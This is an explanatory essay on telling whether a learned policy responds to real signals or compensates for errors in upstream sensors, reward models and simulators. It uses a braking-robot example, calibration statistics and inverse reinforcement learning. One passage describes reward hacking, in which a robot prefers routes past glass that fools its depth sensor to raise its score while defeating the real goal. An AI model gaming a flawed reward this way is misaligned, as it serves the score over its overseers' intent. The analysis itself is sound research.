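# How to tell whether a learned policy responds to real signals or compensates for errors in its inputs

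## What is the difference between using a signal and compensating for a flaw?

In machine learning, a policy is a rule that turns inputs into actions. A programmer can write the rule by hand, but a learned policy is produced by training, which adjusts the rule until it imitates a set of examples or earns a high score. Learned policies rarely deal with the world directly. A warehouse robot steers by distances that a neural network has estimated from camera images. A chatbot's answers are scored during training by a reward model, a second network used in place of human judges. A robot arm practises in a simulator, whose friction and weights only approximate the real ones. The distance network, the reward model and the simulator are examples of upstream components, which are models, sensors or simulators whose output the policy acts on or trains against.

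These components make errors, and some of the errors are regular enough to learn. A policy trained on their outputs may learn to cancel a regular error, exploit it for reward, or use it as a clue about the world. While the error lasts, the resulting behaviour can look just like a sensible response to the situation. Anyone who later replaces the component may find that the policy behaves unexpectedly, and anyone who infers the policy's goal from its behaviour may get the goal wrong.

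### True states, readings and calibration

Write W for the true state, the quantity in the world that the upstream component is meant to report, and Y for the reading, the value it does report. If a wall stands 10 m away and the depth estimator outputs 8 m, then W = 10 and Y = 8. The component is calibrated if

E[W | Y] = Y,

that is, if the average true state, over all the occasions that yield a given reading, equals that reading. To check an estimator at 8 m, one collects every occasion on which it output 8 m, measures the real distances with a laser, and averages them. If the average comes to 10 m, the estimator is miscalibrated at that reading.

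The idea of calibration comes from weather forecasting, where a calibrated forecaster's "30% chance of rain" precedes rain on 30% of days. *Uncertainty quantification for expectation-calibrated predictions* (Gavrilopoulos and Ziegel, 2026) traces its history and gives the version for numerical predictions, using Y for the outcome, which is W here. Calibration is a weaker property than accuracy. An estimator that ignores the image and always outputs the average distance is perfectly calibrated but useless for braking. Exact calibration on new cases generally can't be achieved with finite data, as Gavrilopoulos and Ziegel point out, so real components are at least slightly miscalibrated, and they differ in how badly and how steadily.

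A reading Y can differ from the true value W by a constant offset (Y = W − 2) or by a scale factor (Y = 0.8W). The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), which maintains the international vocabulary of measurement, counts both as systematic error, the part of an error that stays constant or varies predictably across repeated measurements. A correction can compensate for a known systematic error. JCGM defines "bias" as an estimate of the systematic error, though many authors use the word for the error itself. Noise is the unpredictable remainder of the error, and JCGM says its average is generally assumed to be zero.

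Noise that averages zero still makes readings miscalibrated in the sense above. Suppose true distances follow a bell curve around 12 m with a standard deviation of 3 m, and the noise is also bell-shaped, with a standard deviation of 1 m. Distances a little above 8 m are then more common than distances a little below it, so the average true distance behind a reading of 8 m is 8.4 m. A policy that treats such readings as slightly too low is behaving correctly.

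*What the Averages Hide* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports that real depth estimators err mostly in scale. The paper tested 11 recent architectures on 4,406 images of everyday scenes and counted an image as failed when fewer than half of its pixels had a predicted depth within a factor of 1.25 of the true depth. Even the best evaluation failed on 7.7% of images. In 78.8% of all failures, the network got the shape of the scene right and only its overall size wrong.

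Their results also show why it is useful to distinguish a steady scale error from an unstable one. On DIODE, a set of laser-scanned indoor and outdoor scenes, the model Metric3D-v2 overestimated depth by a nearly constant factor of about 1.5 and failed on 99.9% of the images. Multiplying its readings by a constant would correct most of that error, and a policy trained on them could learn to do so. MoGe-2 failed on 19.1% of the same images. Its scale was almost exactly right on average but was too large on some images and too small on others, so a policy would have no constant correction to learn. Metric3D-v2 was nearly unbiased on five of the other six benchmarks, so a policy that had learned to shrink its readings on DIODE would introduce an error on those five.

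Many components also output an uncertainty estimate, which can be wrong even where the depth estimate is right. Kim and Huang (2026), in *Calibrating the Uncertainty of Self-Supervised Monocular Depth without Labels*, compared stated uncertainty with actual error on KITTI, a benchmark of driving scenes. One network's error was 1.94 times its predicted uncertainty, and every uncertainty estimate they evaluated was off, by factors between 0.6 and 6. The usual evaluation misses this because it checks only whether pixels with larger stated uncertainty have larger errors, so halving every uncertainty would not change the score. *A Calibration Audit of Confidence in Feed-Forward 3D Reconstruction Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern for seven networks that reconstruct 3D scenes. Their uncertainty estimates ranked the errors well but were off by a median factor of 2.4. A policy that learns to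 rely less on an overconfident component may look too cautious to someone who trusts the stated confidence.

### A robot that brakes at 8

Suppose a warehouse robot should brake when an obstacle is 10 m away. Its depth estimator's reading, Y, is 20% shorter than the true distance, W, so Y = 0.8W and an obstacle 10 m away reads as 8 m. Training penalises the robot for braking too early or too late based on the true distance, so it learns to brake when the reading is 8 m.

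Suppose a robot's logs show it braking 8 m from an obstacle, where the safety rule says 10 m, but a tape measure shows that it actually brakes at 10 m. Someone who has only the logs may well conclude that the robot has learned to take more risk. Someone who has only the tape measurements will see nothing to explain. Someone who has both will conclude that the robot is correcting for an error in its distance readings. The logs alone fit both explanations equally well in every run so far.

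The size of the error is realistic. A uniform shortfall of 20% is right at the limit beyond which Jiang and colleagues count a whole image as failed. Their tests also found steady shortfalls. On four recordings of flat printed patterns, the models consistently underestimated depth in 43 of 44 combinations of model and recording.

### Where the worry began

*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) documents this problem, drawing on experience at Google. It describes correction cascades as a form of technical debt, which is the long-term burden of building software quickly. A team that has a model for problem A and needs a solution for a slightly different problem A′ can save time by training a small second model to correct the first model's output. Another team then builds a correction for A″ on top of that. Each layer fits the errors of the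 layer beneath it, and the result can be an "improvement deadlock", in which making any single component more accurate makes the whole system worse.

The braking robot is in such a deadlock with only two parts, the estimator and the policy. If the perception team repairs the estimator without changing the policy, the robot still brakes at a reading of 8, which now means 8 m, two metres late. If the control team raises the threshold to 10 to match the safety rule without repairing the estimator, the robot brakes at 12.5 m, two and a half metres early. The robot continues to brake at 10 m only if the teams make both changes together.

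Sculley and colleagues describe almost this case under the heading of unstable data dependencies. An input signal was miscalibrated, the model that uses it has probably fitted the miscalibration, and a silent update that corrects the signal disrupts the model. The team that ships the update may not know the model exists, since other systems often read a component's output without its owners' knowledge. Their remedies are to give the original model the features it needs to learn the correction itself, to build a separate model for the new problem, or to freeze a version of the signal until someone has vetted the new one, though the frozen version may go stale. They argue from practice. The paper measures no cascade, gives no rate at which deadlocks occur, and offers little guidance on how to recognise one from the downstream model's behaviour.

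### Four relations between a policy and an error

In the simplest case, the policy uses a real signal. For example, a robot with an accurate estimator might learn to brake at a reading of 10. The reading depends on the obstacle and the braking depends on the reading, so the policy is not compensating for an error.

Compensation is learned behaviour that cancels an upstream error and so serves the real goal while the error lasts. If a sensor reads distances 20% short and a policy learns to brake at a reading of 8, its choice of 8 as the threshold compensates for the error. The policy is also using a real signal, because the reading still rises and falls with the true distance.

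A policy exploits an upstream error when it uses the error to raise its score at the expense of the real goal. *When Depth Lies* (2026), a benchmark study of scenes with mirrors, notes that a depth sensor pointed at a transparent object can return depth values for the surface behind it. Suppose the robot's training score rewards speed and deducts points for moving fast with less than 10 m of measured clearance. A robot that learns to prefer routes past glass partitions, where the measured clearance stays long, will gain points but eventually hit the glass. Researchers call this behaviour reward hacking.

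A sensor's flaw can also provide a real signal. *Leveraging RGB-D Data with Cross-Modal Context Mining for Glass Surface Detection* (2022) notes that depth readings near glass are noisier than elsewhere and often missing altogether, and it builds a detector that learns the link between missing depth and glass. A robot that slows down where its depth readings drop out is likewise responding to something real, and a better sensor would remove the clue. The glass-seeking robot depends on the same fault, so finding an upstream error among a behaviour's causes does not settle whether the behaviour is good or bad.

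One behaviour can also mix these cases. If the robot with the short-reading estimator braked at a reading of 7, the true distance would be 8.75 m. Lowering the braking threshold from 10 to 8 would correct for the estimator's error, but lowering it further to 7 would need another explanation, perhaps a penalty for slowness in the training score.

Malili (2026), in *Imitation Policies Learn a Proprioceptive Anchor*, measured a subtler mixture. The experiments trained simulated robot arms to imitate human demonstrations, with artificial noise added to the object positions in the training data. Because the demonstrators steered towards the object, the arm's own position already gives away roughly where the object is. Call the position that the arm's state suggests m, the variance of the error in that suggestion V, and the variance of the noise in the reading s². The trained policy acts as if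 it estimated the object's position as

Ŵ = m + α(Y − m), where α = V / (V + s²).

On a nut-assembly task, policies trained with 12 mm of noise in the reading responded to it only 23% as strongly as policies trained on clean readings. Part of this reduction is compensation for a flaw, because the policies discount a noisy input. The rest comes from using a real signal. In the demonstrations, the arm's state carries information about the object, and the better that cue is, the less the policies respond to the reading (the smaller α becomes). Classifying the behaviour as only one or the other would therefore be artificial. The result comes from simulation with synthetic noise and two training runs per configuration, so the 23% figure may not carry over to real cameras, whose errors are usually less regular.

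### Three questions about the same behaviour

"Is the robot compensating?" can mean three things. The historical question is whether the policy would have learned the behaviour if the error had been absent from training. The functional question is what the policy does when the error changes. The representational question is whether the policy computes a correction, in the sense that some internal quantity represents the corrected distance.

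The answers can differ, as four versions of the braking robot show. All four brake at a reading of 8 while the estimator underestimates distance, so all four stop correctly today.

| Robot | Would it have learned to brake at a reading of 8 without the error? | True braking distance once the estimator is accurate | Does it compute a correction? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bare threshold: trained with the short estimator, it compares the reading with 8 | No | 8 m | No |
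| Transplant: trained with an accurate estimator to brake at 8 m, then fitted with the short one | Yes | 8 m | No |
| Multiplier: trained with the short estimator, it multiplies the reading by 1.25 and compares the result with 10 | No | 8 m | Yes |
| Self-checker: trained with estimators of varying error, it works out the error as it drives and divides it out | No | 10 m | Yes |

The self-checking robot could find its scale error by comparing its estimator with its wheels. If the estimator reads short, its reading might fall by only 0.8 m when the robot rolls forward 1 m, and the robot could calculate the scale error from the ratio.

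The transplanted robot really is bold. It learned to accept 8 m, and it stops at 10 m only because its estimator reads short. No experiment on the estimator will distinguish it from the bare-threshold robot, because both apply the same rule to the same readings; only their training records differ. The multiplier robot also behaves identically, but examining its network could reveal the factor of 1.25, whereas the bare-threshold network contains only an 8. Failure to find an internal correction is therefore weak evidence against compensation. Finding one doesn't show whether the robot will cope with a repaired estimator, since the multiplier would keep applying its correction and the self-checker would stop.

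### Flaws in the input and flaws in the training

The braking robot's flaw is in its input. The estimator still gives readings that are too short while the robot drives, so an engineer can replace it and see how the robot behaves. A reward model or simulator is usually no longer running once the policy is deployed, so its errors remain only in the policy's parameters.

Suppose the estimator is accurate, but the robot trained in a simulator where the brakes were 20% weaker than the real ones. Stopping distance is v²/2a, where v is the speed and a the deceleration, so a robot that can really stop in 10 m needed 12.5 m in the simulator. On the real floor, it still starts braking at 12.5 m. Every reading is correct, so the running system has no faulty input to replace. Testing what happens when the error changes now requires retraining the robot in a better simulator and comparing the two policies.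 This takes more work than replacing an input, and other differences between the training runs can affect the comparison.

A single component can affect both a policy's input and its training score. In the glass example, the depth estimator supplied the robot's input and the clearances used to compute the score. Repairing the estimator would change the readings at once, but the robot could still prefer routes past glass because it had learned that preference from the old score.

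## Why does training on a miscalibrated input produce compensation?

The braking robot learned to brake at a reading of 8 without being given the information that its estimator reads 20% short. This required no special mechanism. If training scores a policy by what really happens but gives it only the reading, the policy does best by acting on the true value that usually goes with each reading.

### The best response to a reading

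Take a policy that sees Y and outputs an estimate a of the true distance W. After each attempt a laser measures W, and training charges the policy the squared error (a − W)². Over all the occasions that give the same reading y, the average charge is

E[(a − W)² | Y = y] = (a − E[W | Y = y])² + Var(W | Y = y).

The policy cannot affect the last term, which is the spread of the true distances for that reading. The other term is zero when a = E[W | Y = y], so the best policy outputs the average true distance for each reading. If obstacles are 10 m away on average when the reading is 8 m, the best policy outputs 10 m.

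The derivation doesn't require Y to be a distance. If the estimator reported in feet or arbitrary codes, the best policy would still associate each output with the average distance for that output. Training never uses the difference E[W | Y] − Y, which an observer would call the correction, and the network need not contain a part that computes it. When the component is calibrated, this difference is zero by definition, and the same training produces a policy that uses the readings without correction.

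Real training only approximates this optimum. A network trained on few readings near 40 m may correct them badly, even if it corrects readings near 8 m well.

The result also requires that the training score depend on the true state. If the score is (a − Y)² instead, the best policy outputs Y and reproduces the estimator's error. If the policy can also choose actions that change the error, it may learn to exploit that error. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes a version of this problem in planning, where a robot learns a model of its surroundings and searches the model for good actions. The search naturally finds actions whose predicted performance is high because the model is wrong.

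### A fixed distortion is free until it changes

If the estimator applies a fixed rule Y = g(W) that gives every distance a different reading, the policy can learn the inverse rule, W = g⁻¹(Y), and do as well as it would with a perfect sensor. The policy can correct a steady 20% shortfall or a logarithmic scale this way, but not a sensor that reports 20 m for everything beyond 20 m, because the policy cannot distinguish 25 m from 60 m and can only output the average.

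An invertible distortion causes problems when someone changes it. For example, the braking robot stops too late after its estimator is repaired. The same problem occurs in medical risk models, which turn measurements such as blood pressure into a probability of disease. In *Impact of predictor measurement heterogeneity across settings*, Luijken, Groenwold and colleagues (2019) simulated 432 scenarios in which measurement quality either stayed the same or changed after a model was developed. They fitted each model on 2,000 simulated patients and tested it on another 2,000. When the measurements kept the same errors, the predictions stayed calibrated, even if the errors were large. When the measurements changed, the predictions became miscalibrated, even if the new measurements were better.

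In one set of runs, the new measurements were less noisy than the old ones. The models ranked patients better with them. The chance that a model put a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it rose from 0.66 to 0.75. But the median calibration slope was 3.1, where 1 is correct and a higher value means the predicted risks are too close to the average. The models had learned to give the measurement less weight because it was noisy, and they kept doing so after most of the noise was gone.

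### Two corrections that cancel

Noise therefore calls for a correction of its own, separate from any correction of scale. Write

Y = bW + noise,

where b is the scale factor and the noise has mean zero, variance s² and no relation to W. The best straight line for predicting W from Y has slope Cov(W, Y) / Var(Y). The noise adds nothing to the covariance, which is b·Var(W), but it adds s² to the variance of the reading. The slope is therefore

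b·Var(W) / (b²·Var(W) + s²).

If the distances and the noise both follow bell curves, this line is exactly E[W | Y]. Otherwise it is the best straight-line approximation.

When the scale is right (b = 1), the slope reduces to Var(W) / (Var(W) + s²), the share of the reading's variance that comes from the true state. This is the reliability ratio from errors-in-variables statistics, which studies regression with imperfectly measured inputs. Malili credits it to textbooks by Fuller (1987) and by Carroll and colleagues (2006). *Measurement error in time-series analysis*, a simulation study from epidemiology, describes the classic effect, in which noisy measurements of an exposure make the estimated slope between exposure and outcome too flat. The reliability ratio determines how much the slope flattens. Statisticians call this attenuation or regression dilution. It happens because many of the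 highest readings are high partly by chance, and the true values behind them are closer to average.

Epidemiologists treat the flattened slope as a bias because they are asking about the true exposure, but it is the right slope for a policy that will only ever see readings. Regression calibration, a standard remedy in epidemiology, replaces each reading with an estimate of the true value, which a trained policy does implicitly. *Sensitivity analysis for random measurement error using regression calibration and simulation-extrapolation* explains that the method needs only an assumed noise variance when there are no accurate measurements to check against.

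If the policy has other inputs that carry information about W, the smaller variance V from Malili's formula replaces Var(W). V can be hard to guess from the training data; the classical formula failed to predict the robot arms' response.

Now give the braking robot's estimator some noise as well as its shortfall. Let b = 0.8, let true distances have a mean of 10 m and a standard deviation of 5 m, and let the noise have a standard deviation of 2 m. Then

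slope = (0.8 × 25) / (0.64 × 25 + 4) = 20 / 20 = 1.0.

The average reading is 8 m and the average distance is 10 m, so the best estimate of the distance for a reading Y is 10 + 1.0 × (Y − 8), or Y + 2.

This rule makes two corrections to the reading. The first divides the reading by 0.8 to repair its scale, which multiplies it by 1.25 and increases the noise to 2.5 m. The rescaled reading has a reliability of 25 / (25 + 6.25) = 0.8, so the policy should also multiply its departures from the average by 0.8. Because 1.25 × 0.8 = 1, the two corrections cancel, and the policy's estimate moves by exactly one metre for every metre of change in the reading. Someone who measured only that response would conclude that the policy uses the readings uncorrected, apart from a constant offset.

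The cancellation is a coincidence of these numbers, but any estimator whose noise variance equals b(1 − b)·Var(W) also gives a slope of 1. With the same spread of distances, one example is an estimator that halves every distance and adds 2.5 m of noise. We therefore cannot infer the size of the upstream errors from a policy's sensitivity to its input alone.

Repairing only the scale separates the two corrections. An engineer might multiply the existing readings by 1.25, which also stretches the noise, or repair the estimator itself and leave the noise at 2 m. For each case, the table gives the best rule, its mean squared error, and the error the old rule Y + 2 would make without retraining.

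| Readings | Best slope | Best estimate | Error of the best rule (m²) | Error of the old rule, Y + 2 (m²) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original: 0.8W with 2 m of noise | 1.00 | Y + 2 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Original readings multiplied by 1.25 | 0.80 | 0.80Y + 2 | 5.0 | 10.3 |
| Scale repaired in the estimator, noise still 2 m | 0.86 | 0.86Y + 1.4 | 3.4 | 8.0 |

Multiplying the readings gives the policy no new information, so the best achievable error stays at 5.0. Repairing the estimator does lower it, because the noise is now smaller relative to the signal. The readings' own mean squared error falls from 9 to 4 m², yet the unretrained policy's error rises from 5 to 8, another improvement deadlock. After either repair, a retrained policy would respond to the reading less than one for one. The policy already discounted the readings before the repair, but the discount wasn't visible then, so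 an observer might mistake it for new distrust of the improved estimator.

### Predictors that shrink towards the mean

Adding 2 m to every original reading in this example gives Y = 0.8W + 2 + noise. The best estimate of the true distance is now Y itself, so the component is calibrated. But it still compresses distances, so obstacles 20 m away read 18 m on average and obstacles 5 m away read 6 m. The errors average to zero across occasions with the same reading, but not across occasions with the same true distance.

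Learned predictors tend to end up in this state because the derivation for the policy applies to them too. A depth network trained on squared error approximates the average distance given the image, and where the image is ambiguous, that average lies closer to the middle of the range. A policy that takes this output as its input has nothing to correct, but the predictions cause problems for anyone who uses them in place of measured outcomes.

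Pettersson, Jerzak and Daoud (2026), in *Debiasing Machine Learning Predictions for Causal Inference Without Additional Ground Truth Data*, study this problem in maps of African wealth. Their networks predict a 0–100 index of household assets from satellite images, and researchers use the maps to test whether aid projects made places richer. Suppose the average prediction for places with true wealth W is kW + m, with k below 1. If a project raises true wealth by τ, it raises the average prediction by kτ, because m cancels when places with and without the project are compared. Their networks explained about 75% of the variance in wealth and had an average k of 0.79, so a real gain of 5 points would show up as about 4.

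They propose two corrections that need no new survey data after the map is finished. The linear calibration correction estimates k and m on surveyed places held out from training, then inverts the line and replaces each prediction Y with (Y − m)/k. The second correction adapts Tweedie's formula, a result from the 1950s about recovering signals from noise. It replaces Y with

Y − σ² · d/dY log p(Y),

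where p is the density of the predictions and σ² the variance of the true values around them. The derivative is positive where predictions become more common as Y rises and negative where they become rarer. Subtracting it pushes each prediction away from the nearest peak, which is where shrinkage had pulled it. If the predictions form a single bell curve, the two corrections agree. For the robot's shrunken readings, σ² is 5 and the variance of the readings is 20, so Tweedie's correction stretches every departure from the mean by 1 + 5/20 = 1.25, the same as dividing by 0.8. If the predictions have several peaks, only Tweedie's correction can stretch them differently in different places.

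In simulations where the true effects were known, estimates from uncorrected predictions rose by only 0.54 for each unit of true effect. The linear correction raised this to 1.01 and Tweedie's correction to 0.995. The gains on real data were smaller. Across surveys of about 69,000 village clusters in 30 countries, Tweedie's correction cut the average error in regional wealth from 2.67 to 2.39 points. For aid projects, effects estimated from the map differed from those estimated from surveyed wealth by an average of 0.69 before Tweedie's correction and 0.57 after it. The corrected map therefore agrees better with the surveys, but this doesn't show that either gives the true effect of the aid.

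Both corrections assume that, among places with the same true wealth, the prediction error is unrelated to the project under study. A housing programme that installed shiny metal roofs might break this assumption if the network associates such roofs with wealth.

Removing the shrinkage also makes individual predictions noisier. Pettersson and colleagues acknowledge that the squared error may rise, and in the robot's case it would rise from 5 to 6.25 m². A policy trained on the corrected readings would learn a slope of 0.8 and shrink them again, while a policy trained on the old readings would use the corrected ones without shrinking them and overreact. The same output can't be ideal for both comparing groups and acting on single cases, so a change that correctly removes bias for one user can give another an error to compensate for.

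### Errors that change the decision

Squared error penalises a wrong estimate at every distance, but a robot that can only brake or carry on only has to get one boundary right. It doesn't matter whether an obstacle that reads 24 m is really 26 m or 30 m away, so training on braking outcomes does little to teach the robot a correction for such readings. The noisy estimator's best rule, Y + 2, and the noise-free rule, 1.25Y, both give 10 m at a reading of 8 m, because 8 m is the average reading and a discount towards the average has no effect there. A robot following either rule brakes at a reading of 8 m, so its braking doesn't show which rule it follows.

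The boundary also depends on how heavily each mistake is penalized. Suppose failing to brake for an obstacle within 10 m is penalized nine times as heavily as braking for one farther off. The best policy then brakes as soon as the chance that the obstacle is within 10 m reaches 10%. With the noisy estimator, the true distance behind a reading has a standard deviation of about 2.2 m, and the chance reaches 10% at a reading of about 10.9. This robot brakes at a higher reading than the safety rule's 10, even though its estimator underestimates distance. Its threshold combines a correction for the estimator's error with a safety margin, and someone who didn't know the penalties could easily infer that it was correcting in the wrong direction or not at all.

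Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, made a definition out of the idea that only errors which could change decisions matter. In their setting a forecaster outputs probabilities p for several classes, such as types of skin lesion, and a decision-maker picks the action with the lowest expected loss. Let W be the true class, Ŵ a class drawn at random according to the forecast, ℓ a loss function and δ a rule that turns forecasts into actions. The forecaster is decision calibrated for a set of loss functions if

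E[ℓ(Ŵ, δ(p))] = E[ℓ(W, δ(p))]

for every ℓ in the set and every δ that is optimal for some loss in the set with the same available actions. In words, the loss that a decision-maker expects from the forecasts equals the loss that really follows. The definition implies that no user in the set could do better by following a rule meant for another user's losses.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance of cancer to lesions whose true chance is 90%, and a 90% chance to an equal number whose true chance is 70%. A clinic that treats every lesion with a forecast above 30% treats both groups, and the two errors cancel in its expected loss, so it has nothing to compensate for. A clinic that operates only when the forecast is above 80% operates on the wrong group. If it learned from its own outcomes, it would come to operate on the lesions with the lower forecast.

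Requiring the equality for all possible losses amounts to full calibration of the whole set of probabilities, and the data needed to check that can grow exponentially with the number of classes. But a user with K actions divides the forecasts into at most K groups, and the forecaster has to be right on average only within each group. Zhao and colleagues use this to build a procedure for which the amount of data needed grows only polynomially. It repeatedly finds the division with the largest average errors and shifts the forecasts in each group to remove them. On a set of skin-lesion images, they compared the loss a hospital would expect from a standard classifier's forecasts with the loss it would incur. The true loss was generally much higher. After recalibration the two nearly matched, although the decisions improved only slightly. The benefit was smaller on ImageNet photographs, which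 have 1,000 classes.

*On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) shows that decision calibration is computationally inefficient even with two actions, so checking it may be slow even when it requires only a modest amount of data. The definition of decision calibration also covers only users who see nothing but the forecast. A robot policy often receives the camera image along with the depth estimate, so it could learn corrections for particular scenes even if no average over forecasts would show that they are needed.

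Many systems plan by computing the best action as if the forecast were right, rather than learning how to respond to it, so forecast errors persist unless someone corrects them upstream. In an early study, *Calibrated Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Malik, Kuleshov and colleagues tested such a correction. They gave a planner a learned model that predicted probabilities of future events, and after each round of training they adjusted those probabilities to match observed frequencies on held-out data. In one test the planner ordered perishable goods using sales records for 100 products from an Ecuadorian supermarket chain. With the unadjusted model it ordered too little: 1.0% of the stock spoiled, but unmet demand came to 5.4%, although the score penalised both equally. With the adjusted model, 2.2% spoiled and unmet demand came to 2.8%, and total losses fell from 20,506 units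 to 16,793. A policy trained on actual spoilage and shortages could have reached a similar result by compensation, learning to order more than the unadjusted forecast implied.

Papers in this field still commonly assume a calibrated model. *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees* (2026) uses this assumption to prove that its algorithm explores effectively, and notes that one can recalibrate a neural network's one-step predictions. However, Malik and colleagues point out that an uncalibrated model can still lead to good decisions if it ranks the available actions correctly. For example, a planner makes the same choices with a model that halves every predicted reward as with an accurate one, so its behaviour needs no correction.

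## Can ordinary behaviour or logged data tell the two apart?

A planner that halves every predicted reward makes the same choices as an accurate one, so nobody could detect the halving from a record of its choices. The braking robot's logs have the same limitation. With enough logged readings and actions, an observer can work out what the robot does at every reading, but can't divide that behaviour into a correction for the estimator's error and a response to the corrected distance.

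### One rule, many splits

Suppose the policy corrects the reading with a function c and then responds to the result with a function r. An observer sees only the combined rule

f(Y) = r(c(Y)).

Any other correction c′ that has an inverse can be paired with a new response r′(x) = f(c′⁻¹(x)). Then r′(c′(Y)) = f(Y) for every reading Y, so the new pair predicts the same actions as the old one. Three such pairs are "multiply by 1.25, brake at 10", "trust the reading, brake at 8" and "halve the reading, brake at 4". More logs make the observer surer of f, but all of these pairs fit f equally well. In statistical terms, the data identify f but not its split into a correction and a response.

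A yes-or-no action reveals even less. Someone who knew the response was "brake at 10" still couldn't tell from the braking whether the correction was 1.25Y or Y + 2. A robot that slowed down gradually would reveal more, because each speed would correspond to a different corrected distance.

Logged data can distinguish the two if we also know the true distance W and the training objective. Suppose a laser measures W and shows that an obstacle is 10 m away when the estimator reads 8 m. This reveals the estimator's error but not whether the robot's rule allows for it, since a robot meant to brake 8 m away, with the same estimator, would also brake at 10 m. If we also know that training penalised the robot for missing a true distance of 10 m, and that training succeeded, then braking at a reading of 8 m corrects for the error. Knowing the objective without the laser measurement isn't enough,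 because a badly trained robot with an accurate estimator might also brake at a reading of 8 m.

Variation in the error also helps. Suppose the estimators read 20% short in half of a fleet and 10% short in the other half. Robots with a fixed rule brake at a reading of 8 m, which means a true distance of 10 m in the first half and 8.9 m in the second. Robots that work out their own estimator's error brake at a true distance of 10 m in both halves, at readings of 8 m and 9 m respectively. But if the engineers fitted the better estimators at sites with slippery floors, the floors might explain a difference in braking. Engineers can avoid this problem by changing the error deliberately, for example by replacing the estimators on randomly chosen robots.

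Even such an experiment can't tell the multiplier robot from the bare-threshold one, because they have the same f and differ only inside the network.

### Preferences and biases

The same difficulty arises in inverse reinforcement learning, the task of inferring what people want from what they do. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, give the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. The behaviour fits a student who underestimated the work, which is what most people would conclude, but it also fits one who likes losing sleep over a deadline and then missing it.

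Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone can't settle such cases. They describe an agent by a reward function R, which scores each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the agent's rationality and all of its biases. They assume that the observer already knows the agent's policy π perfectly. Their theorem states that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that

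p(R) = π.

To prove this, let p be the planner that outputs π whatever reward function it receives. As with the braking rule, we observe only the combination of two unknown parts, and a change in one can always make up for a change in the other.

The obvious remedy is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. They then construct three absurd explanations of any policy:

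- The agent values nothing, and its planner simply outputs π.
- The agent gets a reward of 1 for doing whatever π does, and its planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The agent gets a penalty for doing whatever π does, and its planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

A short program can build each of these absurd explanations from π. Any other explanation must also produce π when its planner runs, so it can't be much shorter than π itself. In any reasonable programming language, the absurd explanations are therefore at most a small constant longer than the shortest possible one. If a planner and a reward function explain a policy, reversing both also explains it and adds almost nothing to the length. For example, a careful robot's braking also fits a reward for collisions combined with a planner that always picks the worst-scoring action.

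Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the explanation people would consider reasonable is longer than the absurd ones. They argue that a full account of human biases would need a great deal of detail, such as why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They add that people disagree about what counts as rational, and that nobody has found a simple procedure for separating preferences from biases. These arguments show that the reasonable explanation is long, but it could still be the shortest one that produces the behaviour. The same reasoning also seems to count against simplicity in physics, where one could replace the laws with a bare list of everything that happens, yet few physicists would give up on simplicity for that reason. This objection is weaker against the result about signs, because that result compares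 the reasonable explanation directly with its opposite.

The usual reply to the theorem is that a few modest assumptions rule out most of the absurd explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that the solution is to add assumptions, but stress that observation can't supply them. In *Learning human preferences*, Armstrong (2020) describes an optimistic case where a few labelled examples of biases and preferences let an algorithm interpret everything people have written about the subject. In his pessimistic case, preferences and biases are so entangled that the algorithm makes large errors wherever it has no labels.

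Shah and colleagues assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks, and that either the person is close to optimal or the observer knows the person's reward on some of the tasks. To test these assumptions, they trained a neural network to reproduce the planning of simulated agents with known biases, such as short-sightedness or overconfidence, on small navigation puzzles. Learning the bias could give better estimates of the reward than assuming the wrong bias. However, the neural network planned less accurately than an exact algorithm, and this inaccuracy outweighed the benefit of learning the bias.

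Sometimes the split doesn't matter. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that understanding an agent requires knowing its true preferences, but any preferences that make the imitation work are enough to imitate it. Likewise, an engineer who only wants to copy the braking robot, including its estimator, only needs to copy f.

Human preferences are an imperfect analogy for the robot because its depth estimator is a separate device. An engineer can measure the estimator's error with a laser, look up the training objective in the code, and swap the estimator for another. Nobody can do the same with a person's biases. The theorem is therefore a good reason to distrust inferences from readings and actions alone, but with this extra evidence it may still be possible to tell the two explanations apart for the robot. The theorem applies more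 fully when the objective is unknown, as when someone tries to infer a system's goals from its behaviour.

### When more variables make things worse

Richer logs don't always help, even though they are more likely to include the true cause of an action. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a network that learns to drive by imitating a human. One version receives images of the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The other receives the same images with the dashboard masked. Both predict the human's actions well on recordings, but the first learns to brake when the brake light is on. When it drives by itself, nobody presses the pedal for it, so the light stays off and the car doesn't brake for pedestrians.

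Open-loop tests run a policy on recorded inputs, while closed-loop tests let the policy's own actions determine what it sees next. The brake light predicts braking very well in an open-loop test because the human in the recording has already decided whether to brake. De Haan and colleagues reproduced the effect in two simulated control tasks and three Atari games by adding the previous action to the policy's input. In Pong, the policies with this extra input predicted held-out demonstrations better than the policies without it, but scored lower when they played.

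They also cite another group's results with a driving policy in a realistic video game. The policy predicted recorded driving better when it had access to the car's past positions, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 0.83 instead of 0.99. But it drove only a little over half as far, with 6.5 collisions instead of 3.4 and 2.9 human interventions instead of 1.3. The comparison is only suggestive, because the collision counts varied widely and it wasn't designed to isolate the cause.

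An investigator who analyses logs can make the same mistake. Suppose the warehouse robot's logs contain the depth reading, the motor current and the action taken a tenth of a second earlier. A robot that is braking usually keeps braking, so a model fitted to these logs will predict braking mostly from the previous action. The depth reading will appear to matter very little, even though it started the braking.

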